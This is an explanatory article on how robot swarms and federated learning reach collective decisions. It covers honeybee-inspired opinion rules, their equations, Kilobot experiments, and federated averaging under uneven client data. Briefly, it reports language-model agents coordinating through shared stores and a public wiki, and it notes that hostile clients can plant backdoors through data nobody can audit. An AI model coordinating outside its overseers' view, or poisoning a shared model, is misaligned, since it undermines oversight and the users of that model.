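# Collective decisions among AI systems by swarm coordination and federated learning, and how they fail

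## What it means for AI systems to decide together

A collective decision among AI systems is a choice that a group of robots or programs reaches by combining what its members separately know, without a single member or outside controller making the choice. Engineers have two main ways to produce such decisions. In swarm coordination, members influence one another until most of them support the same option, as when a few dozen small robots settle on one of two places to gather. In federated learning, members train on data they don't share, then merge the results into one model. Federated learning is already in everyday use. *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (McMahan and Thakurta, 2022) lists next-word prediction and emoji suggestions on Google's phone keyboard among its uses, and *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) describes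 systems that span millions of devices, with production use at Google, Apple and Meta.

### The four parts of a collective decision

*The Best-of-n Problem in Robot Swarms*, a survey of how robot groups choose among a fixed set of options, defines a collective decision as one that, once made, nobody can attribute to any individual member. The process can be divided into four parts. Each member holds private information. Members send messages, either directly or by leaving marks that others find. An aggregation rule combines their opinions into one result. The result then binds the group, meaning only that members act on it, including those whose own information supported a different result.

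In a swarm of 20 robots choosing between two building sites, each robot has measured only the ground it has driven over. It signals the site it currently favours to robots within range and updates its preference by applying a rule to the signals it receives, such as copying the majority of its neighbours. The survey treats the swarm as having decided once at least (1 − δ)N of its N robots favour the same option, where δ is a tolerance well below one half. With δ at 0.1, at least 18 of the 20 robots must agree. The designer, rather than the swarm, sets this tolerance.

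The survey also counts task allocation as collective decision-making, as when ants divide foraging and nest-building among themselves. The four-part definition excludes task allocation because no single result binds everyone.

### Models, training and agents

Federated learning trains a model, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. (Engineers also call these numbers weights, but they are different from the weight that an average gives to each contributor.) To set the parameters, a program runs the model on examples, computes a number called the loss that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, and changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this process many times. Even a small model has many parameters. A recogniser of handwritten digits used in the experiments in *Communication-Efficient Learning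 of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2017) has 199,210.

A language model takes a stretch of text and produces a likely continuation. A language-model agent is a program that calls such a model in a loop. The model returns an instruction, such as "read this file", and the program carries it out and adds the result to the text the model receives on the next call. The model's parameters normally stay fixed throughout, so one agent can influence another only by changing what the other reads.

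The communication network is the pattern of who can send messages to whom. In a robot swarm, it links robots that are near one another and changes as they move. In federated learning, it is shaped like a star, with a server in the middle and the members, called clients, around it.

### Agreeing on an option and agreeing on a model

With these terms the two kinds of decision fit side by side.

| | Swarm coordination | Federated learning |
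|---|---|---|
| Private information | What each member has sensed or read | The data on each client's device |
| Messages | An opinion, sent to neighbours or left as a trace | An update: the change to the shared model that a client proposes after training |
| Aggregation rule | Each member revises its opinion in the light of others' | The server averages the clients' models, weighted by how much data each client holds |
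| Binding result | One option, for the case at hand | One model, for many later cases |

The last row matters most. A swarm that picks a bad building site has made one mistake, in a place an engineer can inspect. A merged keyboard model keeps making suggestions for messages that no client had written during training, and a fault in it recurs wherever the conditions that trigger it recur. People also can't read the model the way they can read "site 2". It consists of hundreds of thousands of numbers or more, so they learn what the group has agreed on mainly by trying the model out.

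The two results also differ in their mathematics. The survey of robot swarms separates discrete problems, which have a countable list of options, from continuous ones, such as choosing the direction in which a flock moves. Choosing a building site is a discrete problem, and a point halfway between two good sites may be a swamp. A model's parameters are continuous, so a server can always compute a compromise between two models, though it may be one that no client's data favoured. McMahan and colleagues warn that for general problems of this type, averaging parameters can produce an arbitrarily bad model.

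### Where the ideas came from

The older line of work began with research on termites by the French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé, who in 1959 introduced the term stigmergy for coordination through traces left in the environment. Theraulaz and Bonabeau explain in *A Brief History of Stigmergy* that the idea solved the puzzle of how a colony's work can look planned when each insect appears to work as if it were alone. Grassé's answer was that the insects coordinate through the nest itself. A half-built structure prompts a worker to add to it, and the altered structure then prompts the next action, by the same worker or any other.

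Such a system does not check whether a trace is accurate. Theraulaz and Bonabeau describe a 1978 experiment on a solitary wasp that builds a mud funnel over its nest in five stages, with each completed stage prompting the next. The experimenter made a round hole in the neck of a funnel after the third stage. The hole resembled the one that normally starts the sequence, so the wasp built a second funnel on top of the first.

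Gerardo Beni and Jing Wang introduced the term "swarm intelligence" to the literature in 1989 to describe groups of simple robots that cooperate on a task without a central controller. In *Swarm Robotics*, Şahin (2005) reports that Beni coined the phrase as a "buzz word", and that it lost much of its connection to robots as researchers studying insects and optimisation adopted it. Şahin's criteria for a robot swarm include large numbers, few distinct roles, and sensing and communication that reach only nearby robots. He offers them as a way to judge how well the term fits a system and warns against using them as a checklist.

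Stigmergy has since been observed among language-model agents. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists shared documents, code repositories and task queues as media in which it occurs. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would coordinate this way without any hint that others were present. Each run had four agents running the same model and a store where they could save and look up values. The prompts described the store as a convenience for the agent's own work. Two of the agents each held half of a calculation. In one run, the first could work out that the digits of 861298 add up to 34, the second that those of 659838 add up to 39, and both had to report the product, 1326. Each saved its half, listed the store's contents again, found an entry it had not written, read it and submitted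 the right answer. Two researchers extended the study, each using a separately built version of the environment. With a shared store, both partners succeeded in 49 of 50 runs on one version and 47 of 50 on the other. When each agent had a private store behind an identical interface, no run succeeded.

*Ledger-State Stigmergy* (2026), which applies the idea to blockchains, lists four components from Francis Heylighen's general theory: an agent, a medium, a trace, and a stimulation rule that links the trace to later actions. In the agents' case, the stimulation rule was the fragile component. When Abrahamsson and colleagues deleted the words "check your workspace again before submitting" from the prompt, the number of runs in which any agent running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read another's entry fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50, because agents that had looked once did not look again. Agents running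 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never read one another's entries, even with those words in the prompt. The counts show that information passed from one agent to another, but not whether any agent wrote with a reader in mind.

Federated learning has a shorter history and a different motive. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) traces the term to McMahan and colleagues at Google in 2016. Phones held large amounts of useful text and photographs, much of it private, and the team wanted to train on this data without collecting it. McMahan and Ramage (2017), in *Federated Learning*, presented the method to the public as a way for phones to learn a shared model while the training data stay on the device. Daly and colleagues now propose defining the field by its privacy principles instead of by more rigid definitions. The need to protect privacy and limit communication drove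 the design, and the question of how a group should weigh its members arose as a by-product.

### What falls outside, and some hard cases

Many systems built from several language-model agents do not decide collectively. One program, the orchestrator, splits a task into pieces, gives each piece to an agent and combines the results. The agents may hold private information and send messages, but the orchestrator selects what to keep. Şahin made a similar distinction for robots, arguing that robot-soccer teams mostly fall outside swarm robotics because an external agent assigns the players' roles beforehand.

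Federated learning seems to fit this test poorly because it has a central server. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* makes coordination by that server part of the definition, while McMahan and colleagues call their approach decentralised. Both descriptions are fair. In the standard method, the server picks clients at random and applies a fixed formula to the updates they send, so the same updates always yield the same model. The server therefore lacks an orchestrator's discretion, but the difference is one of degree. An operator who discards unwelcome updates or hand-picks the phones that take part has begun to decide for the group, and McMahan and colleagues concede that clients must still place some trust in the server.

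Asking one model the same question fifty times and keeping the most common answer also resembles a vote, but the runs do not form a group. The answers can differ because language models usually pick words partly at random. Every run still uses the same parameters and the same text, so none has information that another lacks. The tally estimates which answer the model gives most often.

A vote among copies of one model is harder to classify. Suppose that ten copies each read a different tenth of a long case file and then vote on a verdict. They share parameters but not evidence, so the vote meets the definition of a collective decision if someone acts on the outcome. If all ten read the whole file, the vote is just repeated sampling. Even when the copies read different evidence, their agreement can be misleading. Lütje (2026) points out in *The Mechanics of a Swarm* that agents running the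 same model may act alike simply because their baseline behaviour is similar. In that case, the aggregation rule has little effect on the outcome, and ten matching votes provide less information than they appear to.

The agents with the shared store coordinated but did not make a joint decision, because they failed to meet a different part of the definition. They had private information and a channel, and the task supplied a rule, multiplication, but nothing bound them to a joint result. In the run described above, another agent with a separate problem read a stored answer of 77, rejected it as wrong for its own task and submitted 52. With GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, at least one agent read another's entry in each of the 50 runs of the original experiment, but both partners gave the correct joint answer in only 34.

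Lütje's own subject is closer to the border of what counts as deciding together. Between May and July 2026, language-model agents in an OpenAI evaluation wrote thousands of pages on a public wiki for German-speaking software developers, and within a day they had converged on common formats for coordinating. These formats were a result of sorts, but no rule determined when the group had adopted one, and nothing bound members to use it. Lütje classes the wiki as a stigmergic medium and contrasts it with a blackboard, an older design in which programs also write to a shared workspace but a control component selects which program acts next.

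### Is federated learning a decision at all?

A sceptic could accept all this for swarms but still object that federated learning isn't collective decision-making, because the phones have no opinions about the model and don't vote on it. McMahan and colleagues call the underlying problem "federated optimization", which means finding the parameters with the lowest overall loss. On this view, the data already determine the answer and the server only computes it.

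The trouble lies in the word "overall". The quantity that McMahan and colleagues minimise is

f(w) = Σₖ (nₖ/n) Fₖ(w)

where w stands for the model's parameters, Fₖ(w) for the average loss on client k's data, nₖ for the number of examples that client k holds and n for the total. The fraction nₖ/n is the client's weight. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that w is a single number and that there are two clients. Client A has 900 examples and a loss of (w − 2)², so its data favour the value 2. Client B has 100 examples and a loss of (w − 7)², so its data favour 7. The weighted sum is lowest at 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 7 = 2.5. Give the two clients equal weight and the lowest point moves to 4.5. Both values are optimal, each for its own weighting, and the optimisation cannot choose between the weightings because it starts from one of them. Whoever sets the weights settles whose data prevail.

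Weighting each phone by its share of the training examples, nₖ/n, gives the same loss as pooling all the data in one place, so it is a sensible default if the aim is to imitate a central data set. But it also gives heavy users of the keyboard more influence than light ones, and a designer could instead count every person equally. Phones typically take part only while charging and on wi-fi, and McMahan and colleagues expect speakers of American and British English to plug in their phones at different times. The timing of a training round could therefore plausibly favour one dialect, though they did not test this.

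The objection has some force when all clients hold similar data. Nearly the same parameters then minimise all their losses, almost any weighting gives the same model, and "optimisation" describes the process well enough. When the data conflict, the procedure settles the conflict on behalf of people who may not know it exists.

Anyone who relies on either kind of group needs to know whether it settles on a result or can split, stall or keep changing its result. They also need to know whether the result is right, or at least better than one good member would have managed alone. A third question is whether a minority, or an outsider posing as many members, can take control of the group. The last is whether anyone can answer for the outcome when, by design, no single member chose it.

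## How a swarm chooses among options

The rule that a swarm's members follow when changing their opinions largely determines whether the swarm settles on one option, splits or stalls. One rule engineers now give robots comes from honeybees, which must choose a new nest whenever a colony divides.

### How honeybees choose a nest

In late spring the queen and about half the workers of a strong colony leave their hive and settle in a cluster on a nearby branch. The cluster may hold 10,000 bees, but only a few hundred, the scouts, look for a home. Thomas Seeley, Kirk Visscher and Kevin Passino described the search in American Scientist (2006). A scout that has found a suitable cavity returns to the cluster and performs a waggle dance. She repeats the same figure many times, and it indicates the direction and distance of the site. Other scouts follow the dance, inspect the site and may then dance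 for it themselves.

Scouts dance longer for better sites. On her first return from an excellent site, a scout is likely to perform 100 or more dance circuits. A good site therefore gains recruits faster, and those recruits bring in others. In one swarm filmed in July 1997, scouts reported 11 sites over three days. No site dominated the first half of the dancing, but in the last few hours every dance was for the same one. Most of the bees that visit any site visit only one, according to the review *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence in Human Teams*. Few scouts therefore compare sites directly, and the swarm instead compares them through the number of bees dancing for each.

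Seeley, Visscher and Passino tested whether swarms choose well by taking them to Appledore, an island off the coast of Maine with almost no trees and so no natural cavities. They offered each swarm five nest boxes, four with a cramped 15 litres of space and one with 40. Nearly all the swarms chose the large box, although scouts never found it first.

Scouts also act against rival sites. A scout can butt her head against a dancing bee and give a brief vibration, called the stop signal. A dancer that receives enough of these signals stops dancing. Seeley, Visscher and colleagues tested this in *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms* (2011). They offered two swarms a pair of identical boxes and painted visitors to one box pink and visitors to the other yellow. While the choice was open, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts marked for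 the other box and only 24 from scouts marked for their own. Once the swarm had chosen and was preparing to leave, the bias disappeared (185 from the other box's scouts and 210 from their own), and the signals stopped all recruitment.

Scouts seem to treat the choice as made when enough of them are at one site together (a quorum), even if the dancers still disagree. Swarms on the island often took off while bees were still dancing strongly for both of two good boxes. Preparations for flight began once 15 or more bees were at one box together, which meant that roughly 150 were visiting it in all. The team tested this by placing five identical boxes side by side, so that the same visitors spread out and no single box filled up. The four swarms they tried took 442 minutes on average to leave, compared with 196 when there was one box. After the quorum is reached, the bees need an hour or more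 to warm their flight muscles, and any remaining disagreement usually ends in that time.

### The best-of-n problem

Engineers call the general task the best-of-n problem. *How robots in a large group make decisions as a whole* (Valentini, 2019) describes each of the n options by a quality and a cost. Option i has quality q_i, and N_i is the number of robots that currently favour it. The swarm has decided once some option's N_i reaches the threshold (1 − δ)N given earlier, and it has decided well if that option is the best.

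"Best" has a simple meaning in four of Valentini's five cases. If all options have the same quality and cost, any of them will do, and the swarm fails only if it doesn't choose one. If only the costs differ, the option with the lowest cost is best, and if only the qualities differ, the one with the highest quality is. If one option has both the highest quality and the lowest cost, it is best. In the remaining case, options with higher quality also have higher costs, and the problem has no single solution until the designer decides how much extra cost a given gain in quality is worth.

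How hard a site is to find and inspect also affects the swarm's choice, mostly because of the time it takes. Robots that support a distant or hidden site return to advertise it less often, so a poor site nearby can gain an early lead over a good one far away.

### What each robot does

Robots imitate the bees with a cycle in which they explore an option, advertise it and then reconsider. Fuady, Tarapore and Soorati (2025), in *SubCDM*, used a typical version in a simulation of 100 robots on a floor of black and white tiles, where the swarm had to determine which colour was more common. A robot whose current opinion is "white" goes through these steps:

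1. It drives around for a random period, 10 seconds on average, and records how much of that time it spends over white tiles. If it spends 6 seconds out of 10 over white, its estimate of white's quality is 0.6.
2. It broadcasts "white" to robots within a metre for another random period, whose average is the estimate times 10 seconds, here 6 seconds.
3. It picks at random one of the opinions that its neighbours are broadcasting and adopts it.
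4. It starts again, measuring the colour it now favours.

An option's quality affects the swarm's choice only by setting how long a robot broadcasts its opinion. Robots don't compare black with white or send each other their estimates. On a floor that is 60% white, supporters of white broadcast for about 6 seconds per cycle and supporters of black for about 4. Even if the swarm begins evenly divided, about 60% of the broadcasts that a robot can hear are for white.

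Designers can tie broadcasting time to a robot's certainty instead of an option's quality. *Bayesian Decentralized Decision-making for Multi-Robot Systems* (Aguirre, Atasoy Bingöl and colleagues, 2025) simulated 50 robots that had to find the safer of two areas by timing hazardous events. Each robot broadcast its opinion for longer when it was more certain, and withdrew the opinion if new observations made the two areas hard to tell apart.

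### Copying, majority rule and cross-inhibition

The main designs differ in the third step, when a robot reconsiders its opinion. Fuady and colleagues' robots each copy one random neighbour. Researchers call this rule the weighted voter model because robots broadcast better options for longer, which gives those options more weight. Under majority rule, a robot adopts the opinion most of its neighbours hold. Under cross-inhibition, which is modelled on the bees' stop signal, a robot that hears a rival opinion becomes undecided and stops broadcasting. Only an undecided robot can adopt a new opinion.

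A short calculation brings out how these rules behave. It uses a mean-field model, which tracks only the share of the swarm that holds each opinion, on the assumption that the swarm is infinitely large and that every robot is equally likely to hear any other. Let a and b be the shares that favour options A and B. Under copying, a supporter of B hears an advertisement for A at a rate of q_a·a and switches, so the flow from B to A is q_a·ab. The flow the other way is q_b·ab. The difference between them is the equation that Zakir, Carletti and colleagues (2025), in *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases*, give for a swarm without outside disturbance:

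da/dt = (q_a − q_b)ab

If A is better, the right-hand side is positive whenever both options have supporters, so A's share rises until it reaches 1. The ratio a/b grows exponentially at the rate q_a − q_b. If the qualities are 1 and 0.8 and the swarm starts evenly divided, a/b must rise from 1 to 9 for A to have 90% support, which takes ln 9 ÷ 0.2, or about 11 time units. (One unit is the average wait before a robot hears an advertisement when everyone favours an option of quality 1.) Halving the gap to 0.1 doubles the time to 22 units. The swarm therefore takes longest to choose between options of similar quality, although a wrong choice between them does the least harm.

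Cross-inhibition needs a third quantity, the undecided share u = 1 − a − b:

da/dt = a(q_a·u − q_b·b)
db/dt = b(q_b·u − q_a·a)

Supporters of each option recruit from the undecided and lose members to the stop signals of the other option's supporters. A small minority can lose even when it favours the better option. If almost everyone favours B, the undecided share u is close to zero, the bracket in the first equation is negative, and A's share shrinks no matter how good A is.

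Majority rule has a similar weakness. Suppose each robot hears three random broadcasts and follows the majority. If a fraction x of the broadcasts are for A, the chance that at least two of the three are for A is 3x² − 2x³. This is greater than x when x is above one half and smaller when x is below it, so the rule amplifies whichever opinion is broadcast more often. The table applies all three rules to options with qualities 1 and 0.8 in a very large, well-mixed swarm.

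| Rule | Response to a rival opinion | Result from an even start | Result if the better option starts with 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Adopt it | Better option | Better option, after about 15 time units for 90% support |
| Majority of three | Adopt it if two of the three broadcasts agree on it | Better option | Worse option |
| Cross-inhibition | Become undecided | Better option | Worse option |

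Copying is thus the rule least affected by a bad start. Designers who use the other rules have to guard against bad starts. Aguirre and colleagues, who used a form of majority rule, had each robot ignore the majority until it had observed each area at least eight times, so that a few unusual early readings could not determine the swarm's choice.

### Deadlock between equal options

Copying does badly when the options are equally good. With q_a = q_b, its equation becomes da/dt = 0, so a very large swarm that starts divided stays divided. A finite swarm eventually settles on one option, but only by chance.

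Under cross-inhibition, subtracting the second equation from the first, with both qualities equal to q, gives

d(a − b)/dt = q·u·(a − b)

The terms for the stop signals cancel because both sides lose supporters at the same rate, so only recruitment from the undecided changes the lead. The larger side recruits more of them, so any lead grows as long as some robots are undecided, and disagreement keeps producing undecided robots. A perfect tie, with a third of the swarm on each side and a third undecided, is possible in theory but unstable. With q = 1, a lead of 2 percentage points grows to 20 points in about 7 time units.

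Deadlock under copying becomes worse if robots sometimes ignore their neighbours. Let η be the fraction of updates based on something other than a neighbour's genuine opinion, such as the robot's own observation, a stubborn member's message or a corrupted one. If these updates favour each option equally often, copying between equal options gives d(a − b)/dt = −η(a − b), so every lead decays and the swarm returns towards an even split. For the form of cross-inhibition in which a conflicting reading also makes a robot undecided, the lead near the three-way tie grows at the rate (1 − η)/3 − η/2 when q = 1. This rate is positive for η below 0.4, which agrees with the limit Zakir and colleagues report. They report a limit of about 0.17 if a robot instead switches directly to the option it has read.

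The bees' own process has more parts. Reina, Valentini and colleagues (2015), in *A Design Pattern for Decentralised Decision Making*, adapted it for artificial agents and any number of options. With x_i for the share that favours option i, their equation is

dx_i/dt = γ_i·u − α_i·x_i + ρ_i·x_i·u − Σ σ_j·x_j·x_i

where the sum runs over the rival options j. The four terms stand for members who discover the option unaided, members who abandon it of their own accord, members whom its supporters recruit, and members whom its rivals stop.

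In this fuller model, stop signals do not always break a tie, and Pais, Hogan and colleagues (2013), in *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making*, argue that this is useful. They give two equal sites the value v, with discovery and recruitment at rate v, abandonment at rate 1/v and stop signals at rate σ. A lead then grows at the rate v·u − 1/v, which is positive only if the undecided share exceeds 1/v². Stop signals help by keeping that share high, and the strength they need is

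σ* = 4v³/(v² − 1)²

This is about 3.6 for v = 2 and about 1.7 for v = 3. A swarm with σ = 2 would therefore stay deadlocked between two sites of value 2 but pick at random between two sites of value 3. Deadlock over poor sites leaves scouts free to keep searching. In a simulation by Pais and colleagues, the deadlock lasted until a better third site appeared, and the swarm then chose that site. If nothing better appears and energy is running low, the swarm can raise σ until the deadlock breaks.

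### Experiments with physical robots

Researchers have tested these models on Kilobots, robots about 3.3 centimetres across that shuffle along on vibrating legs and exchange infrared messages over a few centimetres. March-Pons, Múgica and colleagues (2023), in *Honeybee-like collective decision making in a Kilobot swarm*, put 35 of them in a circular arena with a radius of 20 centimetres and had them choose between imaginary sites of quality 7 and 10. An undecided robot began to advertise site j with probability

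(1 − λ)π_j + λf_j

where π_j is the chance of discovering the site alone, f_j is the share of robots within reach that are advertising it, and λ sets how much the robots imitate one another. A robot advertised for a time proportional to the site's quality and then became undecided again. These robots had no stop signals.

The team ran each setting five times. When both sites were equally easy to find, the better one led at every level of imitation, and its lead grew as λ rose. In the harder test, the worse site was twice as easy to find, with a discovery chance of 0.4 against 0.2 for the better one. Without imitation, a site's following depends on how often robots find it multiplied by how long they advertise it. This gives 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 for the worse site and 0.2 × 10 = 2 for the better, and the worse site did win. At λ = 0.3 the two sites were roughly even. From λ = 0.6 upwards, the most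 common outcome was a strong consensus for the better site, meaning that more than twice as many robots advertised it as advertised the other. Some runs at high λ still failed to reach this consensus.

Imitation helped here because it reduced the swarm's bias toward the site that was easy to find. It also made the swarm slower to settle, and it depended on robots receiving signals from enough of their neighbours. In the same arena, consensus strengthened as the number of robots increased to about 30, then levelled off. Very small groups never reached a strong consensus for the better site.

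Zakir and colleagues compared copying with cross-inhibition in 24 trials with 50 Kilobots on a square metre of red and blue cells. Each trial began with 25 robots favouring each colour and ended when 70% had favoured the same colour for a minute, or after 20 minutes. Red was the better option, with blue's quality set at 92% or 66% of red's, and the floor was either half red or 30% red. In a small fraction of updates, a robot adopted the colour beneath it, so the 30% red floor pushed the swarm towards blue.

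The robots' final splits followed the pattern that the equations and simulations predicted. In the simulations, copying produced a clear majority between similar options only for a limited range of floors. Cross-inhibition always produced a clear majority, but sometimes for the worse option. The physical experiment ran three trials for each combination of rule, quality gap and floor, which is enough to support the general pattern but too few to measure how often each rule errs.

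### Speed, accuracy and the size of the quorum

A swarm can decide faster by accepting a smaller majority, but chance then has more influence on the result. For copying, the size of this effect follows from the two flows between A and B. Since both contain the same product ab, the odds that the next robot to change its mind moves towards A are always q_a to q_b, however the swarm is split. The race to the quorum is therefore a random walk with a constant bias. From an even start, the better option reaches the quorum first with probability

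1 / (1 + (q_b/q_a)^k)

where k is the number of supporters that an option must gain to get from half the swarm to the quorum. For 50 robots and qualities of 1 and 0.8, the results are as follows.

| Quorum | Supporters to gain (k) | Chance of choosing the better option | Time in a very large swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 robots (60%) | 5 | 75% | 2.0 units |
| 35 robots (70%) | 10 | 90% | 4.2 units |
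| 45 robots (90%) | 20 | 99% | 11.0 units |

Raising the quorum from 70% to 90% removes most of the remaining errors but more than doubles the time. Adding robots also helps. In a swarm of 100, a 60% quorum requires a gain of 10 supporters, instead of 5 in a swarm of 50, which raises the chance of a correct choice from 75% to 90%. Both measures help less when the options are closer in quality. With qualities of 1 and 0.95, 50 robots with a 70% quorum choose correctly only 63% of the time.

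In simulations of cross-inhibition, Zakir and colleagues found that larger swarms made fewer mistakes, as earlier work on copying with 100 Kilobots had. Swarms using cross-inhibition took about the same time to decide whatever their size, whereas those using copying slowed down as robots were added. When robots attended only to one another, copying was often more accurate. A moderate amount of independent looking could make cross-inhibition more accurate by removing the stable state in which every robot favours the worse option, but too much weakened the majority.

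High accuracy under copying can also be misleading. When robots sometimes checked the options themselves, the simulated swarms stayed near an even split, with a slight lean towards the better option. Random swings occasionally pushed them past the 75% quorum, and those runs counted as correct decisions even though the majority would soon have dissolved. Requiring the quorum to last, as in the trials with physical robots, excludes many of these cases.

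A swarm also needs a way to detect that it has reached a quorum. In many experiments, a computer or camera counts the whole swarm, which no individual robot can do. Bees sense how many bees are at the site itself, although the researchers had not established how. In one of Fuady and colleagues' designs, a leader robot collects at least ten opinions from robots within range and records a decision when 80% of them have agreed for 10 seconds. It then enlarges the group and repeats this until two successive results match. The swarm decided about as accurately with some of its members as with all of them, but this kind of rule measures agreement around the leader, which may differ from agreement elsewhere.

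The better rule depends on how the swarm's decision will be used. Zakir and colleagues suggest copying for swarms that report to a human operator, because the operator can tell from a slim or shifting majority that the options are hard to separate. They recommend cross-inhibition for swarms that must act without supervision, such as those choosing which chemical spill to contain first, where an acceptable choice now may be more useful than the best choice later.

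### What the models guarantee

In the idealised model, copying guarantees that the better option wins if it has any support at the start. Cross-inhibition guarantees that the swarm becomes unanimous from almost any start, though the starting point can determine which option it chooses. Both results assume that the swarm is infinite, any member may hear any other, messages are honest, and broadcasting times reflect true quality.

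Real robots receive messages only from those nearby, but movement makes up for much of this limitation. March-Pons and colleagues calculated the communication range that 35 robots in their arena need to form one connected network. The range was about 6.5 centimetres if the robots stood still, and about 3.8 centimetres, little more than a robot's width, if they moved for 8 seconds while exchanging messages. In simulations where the robots never moved, clusters could agree on the worse site and keep that choice despite the rest of the swarm.

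Faulty sensors undermine the link between broadcasting time and quality. Chin, Khaluf and Pinciroli (2022), in *Minimalistic Collective Perception with Imperfect Sensors*, point out that earlier studies of the best-of-n problem had generally assumed perfect sensors. If every robot reads black tiles correctly but mistakes a fifth of the white ones for black, a floor that is 45% black will look 56% black on average. A swarm that follows any of the three rules will then tend to agree on the wrong colour. Adding robots makes the wrong choice more likely, because they all have the same fault. Chin and colleagues' robots correct for the fault before they share their estimates, but this requires the sensors' error rates to be known.

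The models also assume that the options do not change. Once every member of a copying swarm favours A, none advertises B, so the swarm cannot change its choice even if A becomes worthless. Valentini notes that designers who expect such changes prefer rules that keep the swarm from reaching full consensus, so that a minority can continue exploring other options.

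## How federated learning merges many models into one

Federated learning usually produces a model that none of its clients held before, because it averages their models, whereas a swarm that decides by copying can only settle on an option that some member already favoured. Most later methods are variations on federated averaging, the rule that McMahan and colleagues used.

### One round of federated averaging

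Training proceeds in rounds, each with four steps:

1. The server picks some of the clients at random, say 10 out of 100, and sends them the current model.
2. Each picked client trains the model on its own data. It takes a small batch of examples, computes the slope g of the loss for every parameter, and replaces the parameters w with w − s·g. The number s, the learning rate, sets the length of the step.
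3. After one or more passes through its data, client k sends its trained model wₖ to the server.
4. The server forms the new shared model, Σₖ (nₖ/n)·wₖ, in which each client's weight is its share of the training examples.

A client with 600 examples that works in batches of 10 and makes five passes takes 300 steps before it sends back its result. If each client took a single step using all its data, the average would equal one step of ordinary training on the selected clients' pooled data, but training would need many more rounds. Phones have spare processing power but slow connections (McMahan and colleagues assumed uploads of 1 megabyte a second or less), so the method uses extra computation to reduce the number of messages.

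### Who prevails in the average

Suppose three clients hold 100, 100 and 800 examples, and one of the model's parameters currently stands at 0. After training, the two small clients propose +1 and the large one proposes −1. The server computes

0.1 × (+1) + 0.1 × (+1) + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6

Two of the three clients' updates would raise the parameter, but the merged update lowers it. A swarm following majority rule would have chosen +1, and equal weights would have given about +0.33. In effect, each example has a vote, which may or may not be fair to clients with little data. The server also has to trust the clients' data. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* that nobody can audit what informed an update when the data never leave the device, and that hostile clients can exploit this.

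The sum in step 4 covers all clients, but only those the server picked have trained. *On the Convergence of FedAvg on Non-IID Data* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2019) compares several ways to account for the clients that weren't picked, and the choice affects which clients have the most influence on the merged model. The table shows the parameter's new value if the server picks two of the three clients, with each pair equally likely.

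| Treatment of clients that were not picked | Both small clients picked | One small and the large client picked | Average over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their weight goes to the old model | +0.2 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| The server divides by the picked clients' examples only | +1 | −0.78 | −0.19 |
| The server multiplies the picked clients' weighted sum by 3/2 | +0.3 | −1.05 | −0.6 |

Only the last of these rules gives the intended −0.6 on average, but its weights add up to 0.3 for one pair and 1.35 for the others. Applied to whole models, it would shrink or stretch every parameter, so Li, Yang and colleagues assume that all clients hold equal amounts of data when they prove their guarantee for it. They also analyse a rule that picks clients with probability proportional to the amount of data they hold, then gives them equal weight in the average. This rule also gives −0.6 on average, and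 its weights always add up to one.

### Why the clients need a common starting point

Averaging the parameters of two good models can produce a useless one. For example, a model that multiplies its input by p and then by q returns the input unchanged when p = q = 1 and also when p = q = −1. Averaging these two versions gives a model with p = q = 0, which returns zero for every input.

Federated averaging reduces this danger by starting every client from the same model in each round. McMahan and colleagues tested this with pairs of digit recognisers, each trained on its own 600 images. The averaged model performed badly when the two began from different random parameters, but when they began from the same parameters, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either of them.

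With that condition met, local training saved many rounds in the original experiments. The team shuffled images evenly among 100 clients, and a small image-recognition network reached 99% accuracy in 20 rounds, compared with 626 when clients took one step per round. In a test closer to the intended use, the team grouped 10 million social-media posts by author, giving more than 500,000 clients, and trained a model to predict the next word. The model reached 10.5% accuracy in 35 rounds instead of 820. These results are about a decade old, and the largest network had just under five million parameters.

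### Why differing data cause trouble

Much early theory assumed that every client's data come from the same distribution. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* calls this assumption a useful baseline but says it almost never holds in practice.

A two-client example shows what can go wrong. Clients A and B have equal weight and a model with one parameter, w. A's loss is ½w², so w = 0 fits its data best. B's loss is 5(w − 1)², so w = 1 fits its data best. The slope of the combined loss is w + 10(w − 1), which is zero at w = 10/11, or about 0.91. This joint optimum is close to B's own optimum because moving a given distance from each client's optimum raises B's loss ten times as much as A's.

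If each client trains to its own optimum, the server averages 0 and 1 to get 0.5, where the combined loss is three times as high as at 10/11. More rounds don't help, because A and B return to 0 and 1 whatever model they receive. Shorter local training gives results between 0.5 and 10/11. With a learning rate of 0.05, the shared model behaves as follows.

| Local steps per round | Value at which the shared model settles | Rounds needed to cover 99% of the way there |
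|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 15 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 6 |
| 20 | 0.61 | 3 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 1 |

More local training per round reduces the number of rounds needed but moves the result away from the joint optimum. This error comes from the difference in curvature between the clients' losses. If B's loss were ½(w − 1)², the joint optimum would be 0.5, and averaging would find it with any number of local steps per round, even though the clients' individual optima would still differ. A fully trained model shows which parameters best fit a client's data, but not how much the client's loss would rise at other parameters.

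In *SCAFFOLD*, Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019) call the movement of clients towards their separate optima "client drift". They prove that it persists even when every client takes part and uses all its data at every step, so sampling more clients cannot remove it.

The harm from drift depends on the task. When McMahan and colleagues sorted the digit images so that most clients held only two of the ten digits, the network that had needed 20 rounds on shuffled data needed 229. With some settings, federated averaging took about twice as many rounds as the one-step method. But training was faster with uneven data in a second experiment, which treated each speaking role in Shakespeare's plays as a client, 1,146 in all, and trained a model to predict the next character of text. The model reached its target in 41 rounds, compared with 192 when the lines were shuffled evenly. The team guessed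 that a few roles with many lines made long local training especially productive. Very long local training could still make progress stall or reverse.

### What the convergence theorems promise

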